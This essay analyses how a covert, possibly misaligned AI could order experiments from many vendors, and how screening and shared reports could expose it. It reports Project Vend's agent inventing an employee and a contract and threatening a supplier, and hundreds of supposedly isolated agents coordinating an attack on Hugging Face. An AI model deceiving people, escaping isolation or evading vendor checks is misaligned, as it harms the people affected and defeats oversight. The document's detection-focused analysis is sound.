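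Running eight experiments at once doesn't always make the work eight times as fast. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* describes a plan for 192 chemical reactions of about two hours each, which would have taken 16 days one after another. In groups of eight they took four days, only four times as fast, because the robot started the reactions 15 minutes apart and each group took about four hours instead of two. Fifty workshops could start on the same day, but the buyer would still have to wait for the slowest.

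#### Smaller returns from each extra test

Self-driving laboratories often use Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts how well each untested option will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The software then chooses options that are likely to perform well or whose results would greatly improve the model, and updates the model after each result.

Choosing several options at once is harder, because the software must pick the second before it knows how the first turned out. If it takes the ten options with the highest scores, they may be nearly the same, as *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains. One remedy is to lower the scores of options similar to those already picked. An AI that writes sixty coating recipes would need to do something similar, or it might pay sixty shops to test nearly identical recipes.

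Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026), in *tidyHEBO*, measured the cost of larger batches on simulated chemistry and materials problems. They added up the gap between the best result so far and the best possible result over the whole search. Compared with testing one option at a time, the typical increase was:

| Largest batch allowed | Increase in the total gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 10% |
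| 8 | 25% |
| 16 | 34% |

These figures measure progress per experiment, not per week. For a buyer whose rounds take three weeks, a 34% larger gap is a small drawback if accepting it removes most of the waiting. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reported a similar result in a simulated search for better proteins, where testing up to 16 at a time took more tests but fewer rounds.

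Running more tests at once eventually brings smaller gains. In *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024), increasing the batch from one test to 32 made the search almost proportionally faster on mathematical test problems. Increasing it from 32 to 128 still led to more progress per round, but with less progress per test.

In *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (2025), Sin, Chau and colleagues tried batches of 24, 48 and 96 tests on simulated chemical reactions, always with five rounds. On most problems, batches of 24 came close to the best answer, so a buyer who ordered 96 at a time would have paid for 480 tests instead of 120 and gained little.

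The researchers then ran batches of 96 experiments in a real laboratory. For one difficult reaction with 88,000 possible sets of conditions, chemists designed two plates of experiments and found nothing that worked, while the software found conditions with a 76% yield. In another project, the software helped find a better manufacturing process in four weeks, compared with six months for an earlier effort. That wasn't a controlled comparison, and the later team may have benefited from what the earlier team learned.

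More attempts per round can also stop helping once the buyer has sampled enough of the options. In *Comparing metabolic engineering scenarios using simulated design-build-test-learn-cycles* (2026), Van Lent, Moreno Paz and colleagues simulated five rounds of improving yeast that makes a useful chemical. Testing more strains per round generally helped, but in the one case they describe in detail, going from 200 to 300 strains made little difference.

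Using fewer rounds does not always worsen results. In *Agentic LLM Compilation of Adaptive Sampling Policies for Low-Power IoT Sensing*, two language models wrote rules for when battery-powered sensors should take measurements. Each model had 108 trials, which it used in nine, six or four rounds. The average score was 82.30 with nine rounds and 82.87 with either six or four. The difference is small, and this was a software task with only five runs per model on each schedule, but the experiment shows that a good designer may not need results after every few attempts.

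These experiments suggest that software can order dozens of attempts at a time, but they are weak evidence about serial depth because the software chose only among options that people had already listed.

### Agents that hire people

A cloud laboratory has robots for a fixed set of jobs, and an AI needs people for anything else. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill and location, give them tasks and pay them.

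RentAHuman's founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported the claim but described the site as probably a gimmick. By December 2026, the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. A profile shows only that somebody signed up, and the home page doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

In October, the Spanish newspaper El País called the site's success symbolic so far. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) cites MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare's analysis of 779 listings. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by humans, 72 by AI agents and 31 by others, but nobody could verify the labels. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also said that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

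The jobs are mostly simple. A Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign about being hired by an AI. Another listing offered €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Someone did the job, although the listing gave no reason for it.

The Porto job suggests that people will do a strange but harmless task for a stranger without asking why. If so, each vendor in the exposure model would have a low chance of reporting the buyer. But the listing was public, and a journalist noticed and wrote about it. The job is also weak evidence about vendors who would need expensive equipment or might break a law.

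RentAHuman holds the money until the buyer has reviewed proof of the work. That protects a buyer who wants a photograph of a shop window, but not one who has to judge the quality of skilled work from a distance.

#### Running a shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to have its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the project in June 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and wrote to suppliers. Andon Labs' staff secretly played the wholesalers and also filled the shelves, so the agent didn't deal with real wholesalers.

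The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also invented an Andon Labs employee and a conversation with them about restocking. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another supplier and claimed to have signed their contract in person.

Newer models and better record-keeping helped. In a second phase, described in December 2025, the business expanded to New York and London and no longer lost money in most weeks. But the agent was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions until someone told it that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. It also offered someone a job below California's minimum wage.

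In both phases, Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the premises, the legal identity and the people who corrected mistakes. A misaligned AI acting in secret would lack that help. More capable models will probably invent fewer suppliers and contracts, but one agent's false belief could still affect its dealings with every vendor. If the agent wrongly remembers that the primer has arrived, it may tell fifty shops to start work.

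### Copies that work together

Copies of an AI already seem able to coordinate with little effort. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

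A human purchasing department would struggle to keep 700 people working on one project without meetings or managers. But the agents were doing digital work, where attempts need no delivery and results may arrive at once. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. If a set of physical orders were discovered as quickly, it would be before a three-week round ended.

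Physical orders might take longer to notice because the evidence would be spread across many workshops instead of a few companies' computer logs. The chance of exposure therefore depends on what vendors check and whether anyone combines their observations.

### What vendors check

Most vendors check whether the customer can pay and whether the job is legal and possible. Vendors in sensitive trades ask more questions, and some must follow laws on exports, sanctions or dangerous materials.

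Companies that make DNA to order have some of the most developed checks. Laboratories use their products for medicine and ordinary research, but a small number of sequences could help someone make a dangerous organism. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, requires its members to compare each order with a list of such sequences and to check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

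At the start of 2026, governments mostly relied on guidance and conditions attached to research money:

- **United States.** A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that said they screened orders and customers. It didn't cover purely private purchases. In May 2025, an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version.
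- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024. Following it was voluntary.
- **European Union.** In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for sellers. A proposal has no force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

Tests have found that some vendors screen better than others, so written guidance only roughly indicates what happens to an order.

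Cloud laboratories have largely set their own rules for accepting customers. Their software can help screen orders because it receives every instruction before the robots act on it. The limits on GPT-5's recipes in the Ginkgo trial were meant to keep the experiments workable, not to catch a dishonest customer, but a laboratory could use the same design to restrict what an unfamiliar customer can order.

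A vendor that checks instructions also has to know who wrote them. If a person opens the account and an AI sends the orders, an identity check may show nothing unusual. A vendor could ask customers to declare when an AI is placing orders and to name a person responsible for them. Honest companies could comply easily, since someone already pays the bill.

### Pooling vendors' reports

US guidance tells DNA companies to report suspicious orders to the authorities, but those reports don't automatically reach other companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a system that would let DNA companies share data about customers who might be fraudulent or malicious. In the earlier exposure model, shared records matter most against a buyer who uses many vendors.

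Suppose there are 10,000 honest customers and one covert buyer, and each of them orders from ten vendors. A vendor marks an honest customer as suspicious 1% of the time and the covert buyer 20% of the time, independently of the other vendors. (These are invented figures.) Investigators could then choose how many vendors must be suspicious before they act:

| Suspicious vendors needed | Chance of investigating the covert buyer | Honest customers investigated |
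|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | about 960 |
| 2 | 62% | about 43 |
| 3 | 32% | about 1 |

Without shared records, investigators have to follow up every report or choose among them with little information. Shared records let them wait until a second vendor suspects the same customer. They then miss the covert buyer more often, but they also investigate about 22 times fewer honest customers, so they can examine each case properly.

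The benefit is smaller if vendors are suspicious of the same honest customers. Suppose 1% of honest customers do unusual work, and each vendor marks them as suspicious half the time. Even if vendors mark other honest customers less often, so that the average stays at 1%, the two-vendor rule leads to about 110 investigations of honest customers instead of 43. These would include nearly all of the hundred customers who do unusual work. A shared list could make it hard for a small research company to buy anything, particularly if nobody tells the company why or lets it correct a mistake.

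Banks show how quickly reports can pile up. US banks must report suspicious transactions to a central government office, and the law also lets them share some information with each other. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. A bank can face a penalty for failing to report but rarely suffers for reporting too much, so it has good reason to report even weak suspicions. DNA companies and workshops might do the same if a new law punished only missed reports.

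Sharing can also expose trade secrets. A competitor may be able to infer what product a company is developing from the materials it has ordered, and customers may prefer vendors that don't share their orders. Vendors could reduce this risk by reporting to a neutral organisation that stores only the customer's identity, the date and a broad reason for concern. The organisation would tell vendors about a match without showing them each other's orders. This would protect privacy better than a common database of purchases, but investigators would have less information for judging whether a match was serious.

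Pooling works only if identity checks can reliably show that two orders came from the same customer. It also has to be quick, because if matching two reports takes a month, a three-week round will already be over and the buyer will have its samples. An organisation that matched reports within a day or two would give vendors time to pause the remaining orders while somebody asked the customer for an explanation.
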